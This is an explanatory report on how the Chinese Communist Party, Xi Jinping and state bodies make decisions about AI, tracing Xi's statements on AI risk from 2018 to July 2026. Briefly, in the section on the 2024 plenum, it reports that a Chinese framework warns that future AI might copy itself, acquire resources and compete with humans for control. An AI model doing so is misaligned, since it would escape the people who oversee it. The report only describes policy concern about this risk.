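# Who decides on AI and technology in Xi Jinping's China

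## How party and state are arranged in China

The People's Republic of China is a one-party state. The Chinese Communist Party directs the government, the legislature, the courts and the armed forces, and Xi Jinping has led the party since 2012. The same arrangement covers artificial intelligence. Party bodies set policy, ministries carry it out by regulating and promoting AI systems, and private companies build most of the leading ones. It is often hard to tell who decides a particular question, such as whether a company may release a model, because the answer varies with the kind of decision and the party publishes little about how it makes decisions.

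The US Congressional Research Service's *China Primer* (2025) calls China a Leninist "party-state". Party and government hierarchies run side by side from Beijing down to small towns. The party leaves administration to the government, but party rank counts for more than government rank at every level. Most senior officials belong to both hierarchies. An earlier edition of *China Primer* (Lawrence, 2023) found that, among the heads of the 26 ministries and equivalent agencies, all but six were full members of the party's Central Committee and all but two also led the party committee inside their own agency. The person who receives a party order as party secretary is therefore usually the minister who carries it out. *China's Political System in Charts* (Lawrence, 2021) judges that Xi's 2018 reorganisation further strengthened the party at the state's expense.

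### From the congress to the general secretary

The party last revised its constitution in October 2022. The English text, *Constitution of the Communist Party of China* (2023), from the party journal Qiushi, sets out the formal hierarchy. A National Congress meets every five years, can amend the constitution, and elects the Central Committee, which had 205 full members in 2022. The Central Committee must hold a full meeting, or plenum, at least once a year. At a plenum it elects the Politburo (24 people in January 2025), the Politburo's inner Standing Committee (seven) and the general secretary, who heads the party and must be one of those seven.

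On paper, each body owes its position to a larger one below it. But under Article 23, the Politburo and its Standing Committee exercise the Central Committee's powers between plenums, which is nearly all the time because plenums last only a few days. The Congressional Research Service accordingly treats the Standing Committee as the country's top decision-making body. Article 23 contains no rule on who draws up the list of Politburo candidates, and outsiders know little about how people get onto it.

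The general secretary's listed powers are modest. He convenes the Politburo and the Standing Committee and presides over the Secretariat, the office that runs the party's central bureaucracy. Xi has far more power than this list suggests.

The other six members of the Standing Committee each run part of the system. As of January 2025, Li Qiang was premier, Zhao Leji headed the National People's Congress (the legislature), Wang Huning headed an advisory body meant to rally non-party groups behind the party, and Cai Qi headed the Secretariat. Ding Xuexiang was executive vice premier, and Li Xi led the commission that investigates party members for corruption and other breaches of discipline.

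### Government, provinces and army

The premier leads the State Council, China's cabinet. Below him are four vice premiers, who all sit on the Politburo, then the state councillors, who do not, and then the ministries, the central bank and the audit office. The legislature passes laws and approves the budget and the national plans. The party also has its own central commissions, each of which sets policy in one field and coordinates the ministries working in it.

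Provinces, cities and counties follow the same pattern. Each has a party congress every five years, a party committee, and a smaller standing committee that acts for the full committee between its meetings. But a province cannot choose its leaders on its own. Its party committee elects a secretary, but Article 28 requires it to submit the result to the level above for approval. Under Article 13, the level above may also transfer or appoint the people in charge when the local congress is not in session, which is almost all the time.

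The People's Liberation Army, the armed police and the militia formally answer to the party, not the government, through the Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs. Party committees are supposed to decide major questions collectively, but Article 23 of the constitution gives the commission's chairman "overall responsibility" for its work. The constitution therefore gives the chairman more individual authority over military affairs than it gives the general secretary in any other area.

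### Appointment and obedience

Most of the party's hold on officials comes from control of their careers. Its Organization Department recruits and trains officials and assigns them to posts across party and state, including in technology. The department itself picks the presidents and party secretaries of four engineering universities under the industry ministry, among them Beihang and the Harbin Institute of Technology, according to Asia Society's *Technology* (2023), a survey of the bodies in the field. Article 11 of the party constitution provides for secret ballots in party elections and for more candidates than seats. But the results need approval from above, so an ambitious official has more reason to please the next level up than the people who voted.

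Once in post, officials work under "democratic centralism", the party's rule for combining discussion with obedience. Under Article 10, the individual defers to the organisation, the minority to the majority, the lower body to the higher, and everyone to the National Congress and the Central Committee. Members may argue before a decision, and the committee must vote on major issues. If the two sides are nearly level, it should normally wait, investigate further and vote again. Article 17 also forbids any leader, whatever his position, to decide a major issue alone, except in an emergency, which he must report at once.

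Under Article 16, a provincial party committee that thinks a central order is unsuited to its province may ask for a revision. If the centre refuses, the committee must carry out the order and not disagree publicly, though it may still take the matter one level higher. Individual members may also put their reservations on record, provided they implement the policy in the meantime. On major national policy, departments and provinces may only make suggestions.

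Practice may not follow these rules closely. *Understanding China's Political System*, a Congressional Research Service report published in 2012, shortly before Xi took over, said that analysts found the system "neither monolithic nor rigidly hierarchical", with leaders and institutions competing at every level. The party constitution now obliges every member to uphold Xi's "core position", but the competition may continue, because the rules only require people to keep it out of public view.

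### The companies that build the models

Under Article 30, all enterprises with three or more full party members, including private ones, must also form a party organisation. Private firms build most of China's frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. *China's AI runs on American chips*, published by 80,000 Hours, sorts the builders into technology giants (Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, the company behind TikTok) and a handful of start-ups, the best known of which is DeepSeek. According to CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, researchers from Tsinghua University founded another start-up, Z.AI (also called Zhipu), in 2019, and it listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Moonshot, in Beijing, makes the Kimi models. Most of these companies let anyone download their best models, which has made the models popular but kept revenue low. The six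 leading companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. The industry minister counted more than 6,200 Chinese AI companies in March 2026, as Zhang reported for the news service ECNS, but very few compete at this level.

In late 2026 the best Chinese models were probably six to nine months behind the best American ones. Epoch AI, a research institute that combines many tests into one index, puts the average lag since 2023 at seven months, with a range from four to 14. It dates each model from its public release. ChinaTalk, in *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, adds about two months to the American lead because US companies often hold their strongest models back before release. Individual releases have moved opinion much more than the average lag has. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, Axios, in *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), suggested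 that the American lead might have collapsed. But in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American test, K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated network attack, against 28.5 for the strongest US models. By the end of November the leading public American model scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index and the leading Chinese one 47. Tom's Hardware, in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported that the gap could grow to nine months as US companies guarded their models against copying and Washington tightened access to chips.

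### Kinds of authority

The question of who decides covers several different powers, and one person or body may hold only some of them.

| Power | Meaning | In a restaurant |
|---|---|---|
| Final say | Settling a question so that no other person or body in the system can reopen it | The sole owner closes on Mondays, and the staff can only grumble |
| Delegated authority | Deciding in a field for as long as the superior who granted the power does not take it back | The owner leaves the menu to the chef, for now |
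| Coordinate | Getting separate bodies to work to one plan | The floor manager matches the kitchen's timing to the waiters' |
| Advise | Offering a view that the decider may ignore | A wine merchant recommends a list |
| Halt | Ordering a stop to the training, release, export or use of an AI system | A health inspector bans a dish |
| Speed up | Adding money, people or permissions so that work goes faster | The owner buys a second oven before the holidays |
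| Command | Giving orders that subordinates must obey at once | The head chef calls out orders during service |
| Restrain | Delaying or softening a leader's decision | The cooks talk the owner into a smaller price rise |
| Overrule | Reversing a leader's decision while he stays in office | In a jointly owned restaurant, the partners cancel the managing partner's price rise and keep him on |
| Remove | Ending a leader's tenure | The partners vote him out |

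A leader has the final say only if nobody can overrule him. If a firm's partners can cancel a price rise, for example, the managing partner doesn't have the final say on prices. But a leader who has settled every question for years can still lose office suddenly, so evidence that nobody overrules him is little help in judging whether anyone could remove him.

A body that has long made decisions under delegated authority can look independent until its superior objects. An order to halt one activity also doesn't necessarily halt related ones. For example, a regulator that blocks a model's public release has not thereby stopped its training.

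### What outsiders can see

Published rules are the firmest evidence of formal powers, but they are much weaker evidence of how officials use those powers. The party constitution forbids personality cults and one-man decisions, but it also requires members to uphold Xi Jinping as the party's core. Both provisions are in force, and the text does not establish which prevails when they conflict.

Official summaries of meetings are good evidence of what the leadership wants officials to hear and repeat, but not of the argument beforehand. Article 16 obliges party-run media to carry the party's policies and forbids lower bodies to air their differences, so we would expect a summary to omit dissent even if there was some. State media can also choose a flattering measure without printing anything false. In October 2026, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the performance gap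 between the two countries' top models at around 3 percent, a record low, but a small difference in test scores could still mean a lag of several months.

Official announcements of appointments and dismissals are reliable, but they usually come late and often give no reason. In September 2023 Lawrence noted that two state councillors, Qin Gang and Li Shangfu, still held office but had not appeared in public for weeks. Both were removed the following month, and the update by Lawrence (2023), in *China Primer*, recorded that Beijing had given no explanation. She inferred that discipline investigations had apparently led to their removal. It is not known who pressed for the removals. Xi's name on the order makes it very unlikely that he objected, but it does not show that he pressed for them himself.

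Leaks can fill some of these gaps, and they are most useful when others can check them later. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report carried by The Business Times, cited two unnamed people who said Z.AI had missed the planned November date for its next flagship model. Readers can check that claim against the model's actual release. The same report included a single person's estimate that Moonshot's next model might slip to mid-2027, which deserves less weight. An anonymous account of what one Standing Committee member told another deserves even less, because hardly anyone could confirm it and the source may hope to gain something from its publication.

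Outside observers fill the remaining gaps by inference, which can be sensible and still wrong. The party created the Central Science and Technology Commission in 2023 but did not publish its leadership or membership. Asia Society thought Xi might direct the commission himself, given his political commitment to the subject, but the director turned out to be Ding Xuexiang.

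## The general secretary's final say

Xi appears able to settle any question he takes up, including those about AI. No published party rule gives him that power. Under the rules, he calls the meetings of the Politburo and its Standing Committee and chooses what they discuss, but he has one vote, like every other member. The rest of his authority built up between 2016 and 2020 through a title, a reporting duty, a change to the state constitution and a new set of party regulations.

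### How Xi got the last word

In October 2016 a plenum of the Central Committee began calling Xi the "core" of the party leadership. Mao Zedong, Deng Xiaoping and Jiang Zemin had all held the title, but Hu Jintao, Xi's predecessor, never did. The title comes with no list of powers, but it makes it riskier to disagree with him. Party members must uphold the core, so a minister who argues against Xi's known view on chip imports, for example, risks being accused of disloyalty as well as poor judgement. Outsiders can't measure how many objections the title has prevented, because officials who decide not to object leave no record of it.

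A year later, on 27 October 2017, a newly elected Politburo required every member, including those on the Standing Committee, to send Xi a written report on their work each year. SinoInsider's *New Politburo Regulation Confirms Xi’s ‘General Secretary Plus’ Role* (2017) presented this as proof that Xi now stood above the rest of the Standing Committee. SinoInsider is a consultancy openly hostile to the Communist Party, but its argument is persuasive, since equals do not normally file annual reports to one another. Still, the reports only give Xi information and an occasion to criticise, and don't let him decide anything he couldn't decide before. The next Politburo also took up regulations on the party's "centralized, unified leadership" within days of its election, at a meeting on 25 October 2022, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2022).

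The best-known change came in March 2018, when the legislature removed the limit of two consecutive terms on the state presidency, which Xi also holds. The presidency is largely ceremonial, and Xi's real power comes from his party post, which never had such a limit. A general secretary serves five-year terms and can serve any number in a row, according to the encyclopedia entry *General Secretary of the Chinese Communist Party*. But the presidential limit still mattered, because the same person has normally held both offices since the 1990s. Without the amendment, Xi would have had to give up the presidency in 2023, and officials would have spent the preceding years looking for his successor and adjusting their loyalties.

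The Politburo then approved the *Regulations on the Work of the Central Committee* on 28 September 2020, and the party published them in October. According to Xinhua's *CPC releases regulations on work of central committee* (2020), the accompanying notice told members of the party's top bodies to take the lead in safeguarding Xi's status as core. The regulations themselves do not contain the phrase "Xi core". SinoInsider's *What Xi is signaling with Shenzhen trip; analyzing the new regulations* (2020) sensibly suggests that the party left it out because it meant the rules to outlast him. The rules do contain his name, in the title of his official doctrine, and they require members to follow the "two upholds", a slogan that covers both Xi's core status and the authority of the party's central leadership.

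Bao Tong, a former aide to the ousted party leader Zhao Ziyang, concluded in Radio Free Asia's *Chinese Leader Xi Jinping Inscribes Himself Into Party Procedural Rules* that Xi would now hold power indefinitely. He may be right, but the regulations are weak evidence for this because they keep the Central Committee's five-year term and its formal right to elect the general secretary.

### Why the agenda can matter more than a vote

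According to SinoInsider's English summary of the 2020 regulations, the general secretary "sets the meeting agenda for the Politburo and its Standing Committee". More than half the members must attend, which means at least four on the Standing Committee, and a simple majority carries a proposal. In *Mapping the power of the Party Centre*, Ling Li (2020) examined each power in the regulations and found that the general secretary has no veto and no casting vote on national policy. Jiang Zemin similarly once said that the Standing Committee decided by majority and that he had one vote.

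Suppose that four of the seven members want to ban the free download of frontier AI models, and Xi does not. Xi would lose a vote by four to three, but he can keep the models available by leaving the ban off the agenda, because his colleagues have no right to list it themselves. He can wait until one of the four retires or changes position, then hold the vote and win it.

Putting an item on the agenda doesn't commit him to a decision either. Li points out that no firm rule governs when these meetings take place or how long they last, so a convener who faces opposition can delay a decision. The party also advises waiting when a vote is nearly tied, which gives him an acceptable excuse for the delay.

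The order of votes can matter as well. For example, the seven members might have three options for new models: a ban on release, a licence for each release, or free release. Two members might prefer the options in that order. Two others might prefer licences, then free release, then a ban. The remaining three might prefer free release, then a ban, then licences. A ban would beat licences by five to two, licences would beat free release by four to three, and free release would beat a ban by five to two. No option beats both others, so the result depends on which pair the chair puts to the vote first.

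| First vote | Winner | Second vote | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban or licences | Ban | Ban or free release | Free release |
| Licences or free release | Licences | Licences or ban | Ban |
| Free release or ban | Free release | Free release or licences | Licences |

A chair who knows his colleagues' preferences can get any of the three results without changing anyone's mind. Whether Xi has ever needed to do this is unknown. Little is public about how the Standing Committee votes, and it may often agree without voting.

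Controlling the agenda is much more useful for stopping a policy than for starting one. To adopt a ban of his own, Xi would formally need three colleagues to vote with him. SinoInsider suggested that he could do it with two, by calling a meeting of only four members. That would work only if a decision requires a majority of those present rather than of all seven members, and it would be a reckless way to treat those who were absent.

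He also has powers outside meetings. The Secretariat answers to the Politburo, the Standing Committee and the general secretary. Li notes that the Politburo and the Standing Committee can instruct it only by collective decision, while the general secretary can do so alone. The 2020 regulations also give him the power to direct the work of the central commissions, which submit their decisions to the Standing Committee "if necessary". Li found no earlier published rule that gave a general secretary this power. This power matters for technology because a commission can settle a policy and set ministries to work on it before the full Politburo has discussed it.

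The general secretary's power has limits. Severely punishing a Central Committee member requires a collective decision, and he does not seem to have sole control over the agendas of the committee's plenums. CCP Watch, a website that follows party documents, wrote that he chooses the topics, but Li, in a more detailed breakdown, assigns that job to the Politburo.

Another source of power is the vagueness of the term "party centre". Under Article 5 of the regulations, only the party centre may decide or interpret major national policy. The regulations describe the Central Committee, the Politburo and the Standing Committee together as the party's brain but, as Li (2020) observed in *Appeal of Strategic Ambiguity on Party Centre*, they do not define the term. A small group can therefore act in the name of a much larger one. For example, the Politburo approved these regulations, and the party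 issued them in the centre's name on 30 September 2020. They took effect without a prior vote by the Central Committee, which Mai, in *Xi Jinping to tighten grip on power with new rules*, expected to approve them at its plenum in late October.

Analysts disagree about how much of this is new. Deng Yuwen, a former deputy editor of a newspaper run by the party's top academy, told Mai that the regulations raised Xi above the other Standing Committee members, because under the constitution the general secretary had been more of a convener. Responding to this kind of argument, Li says that most of the arrangements date from the 1982 party constitution and that leaders have observed them ever since. If Li is right, Hu Jintao had much the same control over meetings and was still a far weaker leader. Control of the agenda would then explain how a general secretary can block his colleagues, but not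 why Xi dominates them. More likely explanations are his "core" title, the yearly reports, his open-ended tenure and his influence over promotions.

### Attention, authorship and command

Xi did not necessarily make every decision that carries his name. Having the final say is different from paying attention to a subject, writing a policy or commanding the people who carry it out.

When Xi visits a chip laboratory, officials conclude that chips matter and money may follow, even if he has not decided anything. Leaders mostly approve texts that other people draft, so Xi can have the final say on a plan without having written any of it. A ministry can also build a whole programme around one of his phrases without his choosing any of its contents. The official who tells companies what to do may have had no part in the decision, and Xi may never learn exactly how that official applied it.

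Xi's best-reported personal decision on technology is probably the halt to Ant Group's stock-market listing in 2020. Ant runs Alipay, one of China's two main payment apps, and expected to raise about $34 billion. On 24 October its controlling shareholder, Jack Ma, criticised financial regulators in a speech. On 3 November, two days before trading was due to begin, the Shanghai Stock Exchange suspended the listing. Jing Yang and Lingling Wei reported in the Wall Street Journal later that month that Xi had made the decision personally. Their sources were unnamed Chinese officials, so the evidence is much weaker than an official record. But their report is plausible, because a stock exchange would be unlikely to stop the world's largest listing at two days' notice on its own initiative.

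If the report is correct, Xi decided whether Ant's listing would go ahead, and nobody at Ant, the exchange or the regulators could reopen the question afterwards. Other people did most of the remaining work. Financial regulators had already drafted stricter rules for online lending, which they published the day before the suspension, and the exchange issued the suspension order.

By contrast, Premier Li Qiang and the ministries most likely used delegated authority to decide on the "AI Plus" programme, which aims to spread AI through the economy. Li announced it in March 2024. A State Council meeting he chaired approved the detailed plan in July 2025, and the State Council published it in August, with the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning ministry, as coordinator. Like most Chinese policy documents of the period, the plan instructs officials to follow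 Xi Jinping Thought. Xi presumably supported the programme and could have stopped it, but there is no public evidence that he chose between competing versions, and the State Council made the formal decision.

Xi's name is on the plan that he seems to have left to others, while the exchange ordered Ant's suspension in its own name. Whether his name appears on a document is therefore poor evidence of whether he made the decision.

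### Does Xi centralise or delegate?

Observers disagree about how much Xi leaves to other people. Deng Yuwen and Bao Tong both hold that he has steadily gathered power, and their main evidence is the 2020 regulations. SinoInsider agrees that he has gained power. It counted nine uses of phrases tied to Xi or to central authority in the regulations, against three for collective leadership and democratic centralism. That count doesn't establish much, since party drafters repeat whatever phrases are in fashion. SinoInsider's better evidence is a rule that Politburo members must consult the party centre on major decisions and get approval for important changes while carrying them out. SinoInsider expected this to give Xi the last word on everything that mattered and to create a bottleneck, with too many decisions waiting for him. It still thought he was less than all-powerful, because he had kept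 the language of collective leadership.

The argument that Xi is delegating more rests on appointments in his third term. Zheng, in *China reveals Ding Xuexiang as head of Communist Party science and technology*, treated Ding's post as a sign that Xi was handing over more power. Li Qiang had taken charge of the new Central Finance Commission, and Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, had replaced Xi as head of the Cyberspace Affairs Commission, which makes internet policy. Neil Thomas, who studies Chinese politics at the Asia Society, told Zheng that the science appointment suggested Xi felt more secure than in his first two terms. On this view, Xi is delegating more because he no longer fears that his colleagues will use their new responsibilities against him.

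Of these three appointments, only the cyberspace one clearly moved a job away from Xi, who had held it before. The finance and science commissions were new in 2023, so he had never chaired either. He gave the cyberspace post to a close aide, though, and under the 2020 regulations he still directs the work of the commissions that other people chair.

The evidence for centralising comes mostly from rules written between 2016 and 2020, while the evidence for delegating comes from appointments made in 2023 or later. It seems most likely that Xi secured the final say first and then delegated routine work, knowing that he could take it back. This account fits the rules and the appointments about equally well. It is still disputed whether people such as Ding and Cai now settle important questions that Xi would once have settled himself.

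A newer set of rules has not resolved this. On 30 June 2025 Xi chaired a Politburo meeting on regulations for the central commissions. Xinhua's *Xi chairs CPC leadership meeting to review work regulations on decision-making, deliberation* (2025) said the regulations would further standardise how the party sets up these bodies, what they do and how they operate. Jamestown Foundation's *Divergent Implications for Xi's Power From New Party Regulations* set out two opposite interpretations, and the stated aim of standardisation fits both. If Xi remains supreme, the rules tighten his control and give Cai Qi more formal authority. If other leaders are gaining ground, they may be using the rules to make Xi follow procedure.

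A disagreement between delegates would be more informative than another rulebook. Suppose the NDRC wants companies to release AI models faster and the internet regulator wants longer checks. If Ding or Cai settled several such disputes and the ministries complied without waiting for Xi, that would favour the delegating reading, whereas the centralising one would gain support if even minor disputes stalled until Xi gave an instruction. A decision that Xi leaves alone is less useful evidence, because a careful subordinate may have guessed what he wanted. The clearest evidence of delegation would be a major decision that Xi let stand even though it went against his known preference.

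## What Xi and the Politburo have said about AI

Since 2018 Xi has repeatedly called for faster AI development, and his warnings about the risks have grown stronger. He spoke of "potential risks" in 2018 and "unprecedented" ones in 2025, and in July 2026 he asked for measures against "loss of control". He did not ask companies to slow down in any of these speeches.

What officials must do about Xi's wishes depends largely on whether those wishes appear in a speech, a party decision, a plan or a law.

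### What each kind of text can do

If Xi wanted companies to test new AI models for dangerous abilities before release, the easiest step would be to mention it at a Politburo study session, where members hear an expert lecture and Xi then gives a speech. Under Xi, these sessions have taken place about every six weeks, according to *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. ChinaTalk notes that the public gets only a summary of Xi's closing comments.

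A study session doesn't require companies to test anything, but officials do react to the signal. About a week after the 2025 session on AI, Lingua Sinica's *Directing AI* reported that provincial leaders were scrambling to show that they shared Xi's priorities.

A plenum decision is an instruction to ministries. If the Central Committee called for a testing system, they would have to create one, though they might have years to do it and wide freedom over the details.

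A five-year plan adds projects and targets. The plan for 2021 to 2025, for example, aimed to raise the core digital industries to 10 percent of GDP. The draft of the next plan, which the China newsletter Sinocism published in machine translation as *China's 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, puts their share above 10.5 percent. Officials can miss a target without breaking any law, but their superiors can easily judge them by it.

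A regulator could fine a company for skipping the test only under a law or a regulation with legal force. Most companies would probably start testing before such a rule existed, because they need the goodwill of officials who have read Xi's speech.

### The 2018 study session

The Politburo held its first study session on AI on 31 October 2018, a year after the government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy, published the official summary in full in *Translation* (2018).

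Xi argued for speed mostly because of international competition. He called "accelerating" AI development "an important strategic handhold" for gaining the initiative in global science and technology. He also told officials to "move ahead steadily", the closest he came to urging caution about the pace.

Risk came up near the end, in a passage about using AI in public services and policing. Xi asked officials to analyse and prevent "potential risks" and to make AI "secure, reliable, and controllable". He wanted research on legal, ethical and social questions, followed by laws and ethical principles. The summary mentions no specific danger and no agency responsible for preventing one.

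### The Third Plenum's safety clause

In July 2024 the Central Committee's third plenum adopted a long decision on economic and social reform. One clause told officials to "institute oversight systems to ensure AI safety". Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, quote this translation in DigiChina's *Forum* on the Politburo's later AI session. The plenum was ordering a system to make AI what Xi had said in 2018 it ought to be. The decision gave officials until 2029 to complete its reforms.

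The safety clause does not mention speed. It appears in a passage on public safety, near items on food and drug safety, biosecurity and cyber security. In a separate clause, in a passage on managing online content and public opinion, the drafters called for better ways to develop and manage generative AI, which produces text and images. They therefore probably had more than censorship in mind when they wrote the safety clause.

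Four later developments could be partly a result of it:

- In September 2024 a national standards committee published a voluntary *AI Safety Governance Framework*. Among many other risks, it mentioned that future AI might copy itself, acquire resources and compete with humans for control. But the committee presented the framework as a way of carrying out a diplomatic initiative that Xi had announced in 2023, so the connection to the plenum is a guess.
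- In February 2025 the government revised its national emergency plan. Wagner and Zhou note that the new version refers to mechanisms similar to monitoring, early warning and emergency response for AI.
- China also now has an AI Safety and Development Association. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment describes it, in the same DigiChina collection, as China's self-proclaimed equivalent of the AI safety institutes that other governments have set up. It is not a regulator.
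- In October 2025 the legislature amended the Cybersecurity Law, with effect from January 2026. A new article commits the state to stronger monitoring and assessment of AI risks and stronger safety supervision.

The amended law is the closest match because of its wording and because it is binding. But the article puts a general duty on "the state", without naming a regulator for AI safety or requiring any company to test a model. China's main rules for public chatbots date from 2023, so they can't be the result of the clause. The public record ends with the amended law, and it is unclear whether officials regard the article as the system the plenum ordered or as a first step towards one.

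### What changed between 2018 and 2025

The Politburo discussed AI again on 25 April 2025, a few months after DeepSeek's models surprised the industry abroad. The summaries of the two meetings differ on most of the main points.

| Point | October 2018 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Topic of the session | The current state of AI and its trends | The development and supervision of AI |
| Reason to hurry | Gaining the initiative in global technology competition | Taking the lead, and keeping the initiative in both development and governance |
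| Admitted weaknesses | Unspecified "shortcomings" | Basic theory and key core technologies |
| Technical priorities | Basic theory and "critical and core technologies" | The same, with high-end chips and basic software named |
| Who should innovate | Scientists, guided by demand and the market | A system led by companies, with the state concentrating resources |
| Description of risk | "Potential risks" | "Unprecedented risks and challenges" |
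| Response to risk | Research, laws, institutions and ethical principles | Faster work on laws, policies, norms for use and ethical principles, plus monitoring, early warning and emergency response |
| Other countries | Competitors | Competitors, but also partners in global rules and recipients of Chinese help |

Xi called for faster regulation of AI as well as faster development. He said China needed breakthroughs in theory, methods and tools to "take the lead and gain an advantage", according to *At the 20th collective study session of the CCP Politburo*, a bilingual text from CSIS, a Washington think tank. He wanted officials to use the "new whole-nation system", the official name for concentrating state, business and research resources on chosen technologies. He also wanted growth to be "healthy and orderly", and told officials to "hasten" the writing of rules.

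Chips received more emphasis because the United States had restricted exports of advanced chips to China since 2022, and Xi now admitted to "shortcomings and weaknesses" in core technologies. His admission is missing from the CSET translation but appears in the official English version, Xinhua's *Xi urges promoting healthy and orderly development of AI* (2025).

The new wording on risk is harder to interpret. It takes up a whole paragraph of the summary, which Wagner and Zhou call unusual for such a high-level text, and they say the leadership had never before called AI risks "unprecedented". Xi also gave some idea of what an oversight system might contain. In a hypothetical case under his approach, the authorities might notice that criminals were using a new model to break into banks, warn other banks, and then restrict access to the model. The summary itself contains no scenario and doesn't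 identify who would run the system.

Specialists disagreed about how much had changed. Singer thought the passage signalled "imminent regulatory action". Helen Toner of CSET was struck by how little was new, since the summary did not mention large language models, AI agents or artificial general intelligence (AI that matches humans across most tasks). She added that the lecturer, Zheng Nanning, came from an older branch of the field. Wagner and Zhou, taking a position between the two, thought Xi had amplified existing priorities but doubted that he would speed up the standards agencies, which already had detailed work plans.

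Wagner and Zhou's view seems the most convincing. A public instruction to write rules faster gives regulators a reason to act but doesn't settle which rules they should write. Toner is right that a leader focused on the newest systems would probably have mentioned them, but the summary may have left that out.

### The five-year plan

In October 2025 the Central Committee adopted its recommendations for the 2026 to 2030 plan. They called for faster AI innovation and for China to seize the commanding heights of AI's industrial uses. The main AI passage called for stronger governance and for better laws, policies, norms for use and ethical principles, the same four items Xi had listed in April. It did not include his description of the risks as unprecedented or his call for monitoring and emergency response, although another part of the recommendations listed AI among the fields in which China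 should build up its national-security capacity.

The government then wrote the plan and submitted a draft to the legislature in March 2026. Three chapters of the Sinocism translation cover the subject most directly. The title of Chapter 12 refers to an "efficient supply" of computing power, algorithms and data, a phrase the party had used in its recommendations. Chapter 13 is about spreading digital technology through the economy, and Chapter 14 is about a "healthy and orderly" environment for its development.

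The draft's opening survey of China's difficulties lists property, local government debt and small banks, but not AI, as areas where preventing risk will be hard. The omission suggests that planners treated AI mainly as a source of growth. It doesn't mean the leadership considers AI safe, because property and debt were already causing losses in 2026, while most of the feared harms from AI had yet to happen.

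### Two speeches in January 2026

On 20 January 2026 Xi used his annual speech at the Central Party School to explain the coming plan to provincial and ministerial leaders. Trivium China judged that the speech's main subject was manufacturing (*Xi wants top officials focused on manufacturing*, 2026). Xi's two examples of a changing situation were AI and China's shrinking population.

Qiushi published the speech on 30 April as *在省部级主要领导干部学习贯彻党的二十届四中全会精神专题研讨班上的讲话* (Xi, 2026). Xi said that the technological revolution led by AI was advancing through "accelerating breakthroughs" and changing how people live, study and work. He also told officials not to rush into new industries just because everyone else was. On risk, he said only that the change brought "some latent dangers", which made it more important to use the opportunities and govern the risks. This was milder than his language in April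 2025.

Press reports made the speech sound more dramatic. Tom's Hardware's *Xi Jinping calls AI ‘epoch-making’ as China’s focus tightens on domestic tech* cited the South China Morning Post for a quotation in which Xi called AI an "epoch-making technological transformation". TechRadar's *Xi Jinping says 'epoch-making technological transformation' of AI* repeated it, citing Tom's Hardware, so the three outlets count as one source. The phrase does not appear in the Qiushi text. Xi may have said it and editors removed it, or it may have come from a different speech or commentary.

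In the same speech, Xi said that the party centre takes the decisions and drafts the proposals for each plan, and that the plan then turns the party's position into "the will of the state". By this account, the legislature approves a plan after the party has settled its direction.

Ten days later, on 30 January, the Politburo held a study session on "future industries", a category that covers several emerging technologies. According to the summary published the next day, translated in CSIS's *At the 24th collective study session of the CCP Politburo*, Xi told officials to "guard against related risks". Four months later, Qiushi published a longer version of his speech, *前瞻布局和发展未来产业* (roughly, "Planning ahead for and developing future industries") (Xi 2026). The first risk he listed there was "loss of control of technology", followed by breakdowns in ethics and the misuse of data. He also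 warned against letting too many departments issue their own policies.

The two versions show how much a summary can leave out. Xi had raised loss of control with the Politburo in January, but for four months the public record referred only vaguely to risk. He may have been equally specific about AI in 2018 or 2025. Editors may also have changed the longer text after the meeting, so it isn't a perfect record of what he said.

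### July 2026: human control

Xi discussed AI at length twice in July 2026. Speaking about AI's rapid rise at a national science conference on July 8, he said the situation "spurs us on, and also presses us". The Taiwanese news site UDN reported the remark in *「人工智能」主題 兩次進入中共中央政治局的集體學習議程*, an article on the Politburo's two AI sessions.

On the 17th, Xi opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai, attending in person for the first time (Vaid, *China's Xi Jinping calls for AI development cooperation*, 2026). The day before, 29 countries had signed an agreement to create a World AI Cooperation Organization headquartered there (China Daily, *Xi calls for equitable AI governance*, 2026). Unusually, the full text of a major speech by Xi on AI was available to the public on the day he gave it.

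In the official English version, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi 2026), Xi compared AI to a fine horse that should gallop "with both speed and stability". He said that countries should ensure AI is "always under human control" and "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". He also recommended laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response to every country, the same list he had given Chinese officials in 2025.

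The English text omits part of Xi's argument. It says that AI is advancing "at a staggering speed" and that governments must therefore act. In the Chinese text, *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系*, Xi (2026) said that the faster the technology moves, the more promptly governments must improve their measures against loss of control. Safety work therefore has to keep up with development, but Xi did not suggest holding development back until it does.

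In January Xi had mentioned loss of control as a danger of new technology in general. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, writing in DigiChina's *Forum*, said his July speech was his first known use of the term specifically for AI. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group noticed that Xi also raised safety earlier in the speech than Chinese leaders usually had. In previous speeches it usually came near the end, often in a single sentence, but in July it was the second of Xi's four main points.

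The speech created no duty for any Chinese company. Xi's line about human control was one of several proposals to foreign governments, and when he discussed China he mostly praised what it was already doing. He also encouraged countries to share AI openly, which is hard to combine with constant human control because a developer can't recall a model once thousands of people have downloaded it. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China concluded that Beijing was not ready to give up open models, but she expected more testing and stricter rules before release.

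### What "safety" means

Specialists disagree about which dangers Xi has in mind, partly because the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. DigiChina translated Xi's standard phrase as "secure, reliable, and controllable" in 2018, while translators of the 2025 summary used "safe" or "safety". Either translation can be right, depending on the context.

"Controllable" is no clearer, because the 2025 summary uses it twice with different meanings. Xi wanted "autonomous and controllable" chips and software, meaning technology that foreign governments could not cut off. He also wanted AI itself to be controllable, which presumably refers to how the systems behave or how people use them. Arcesati adds that in Chinese AI policy the word can also refer to political control or cyber security.

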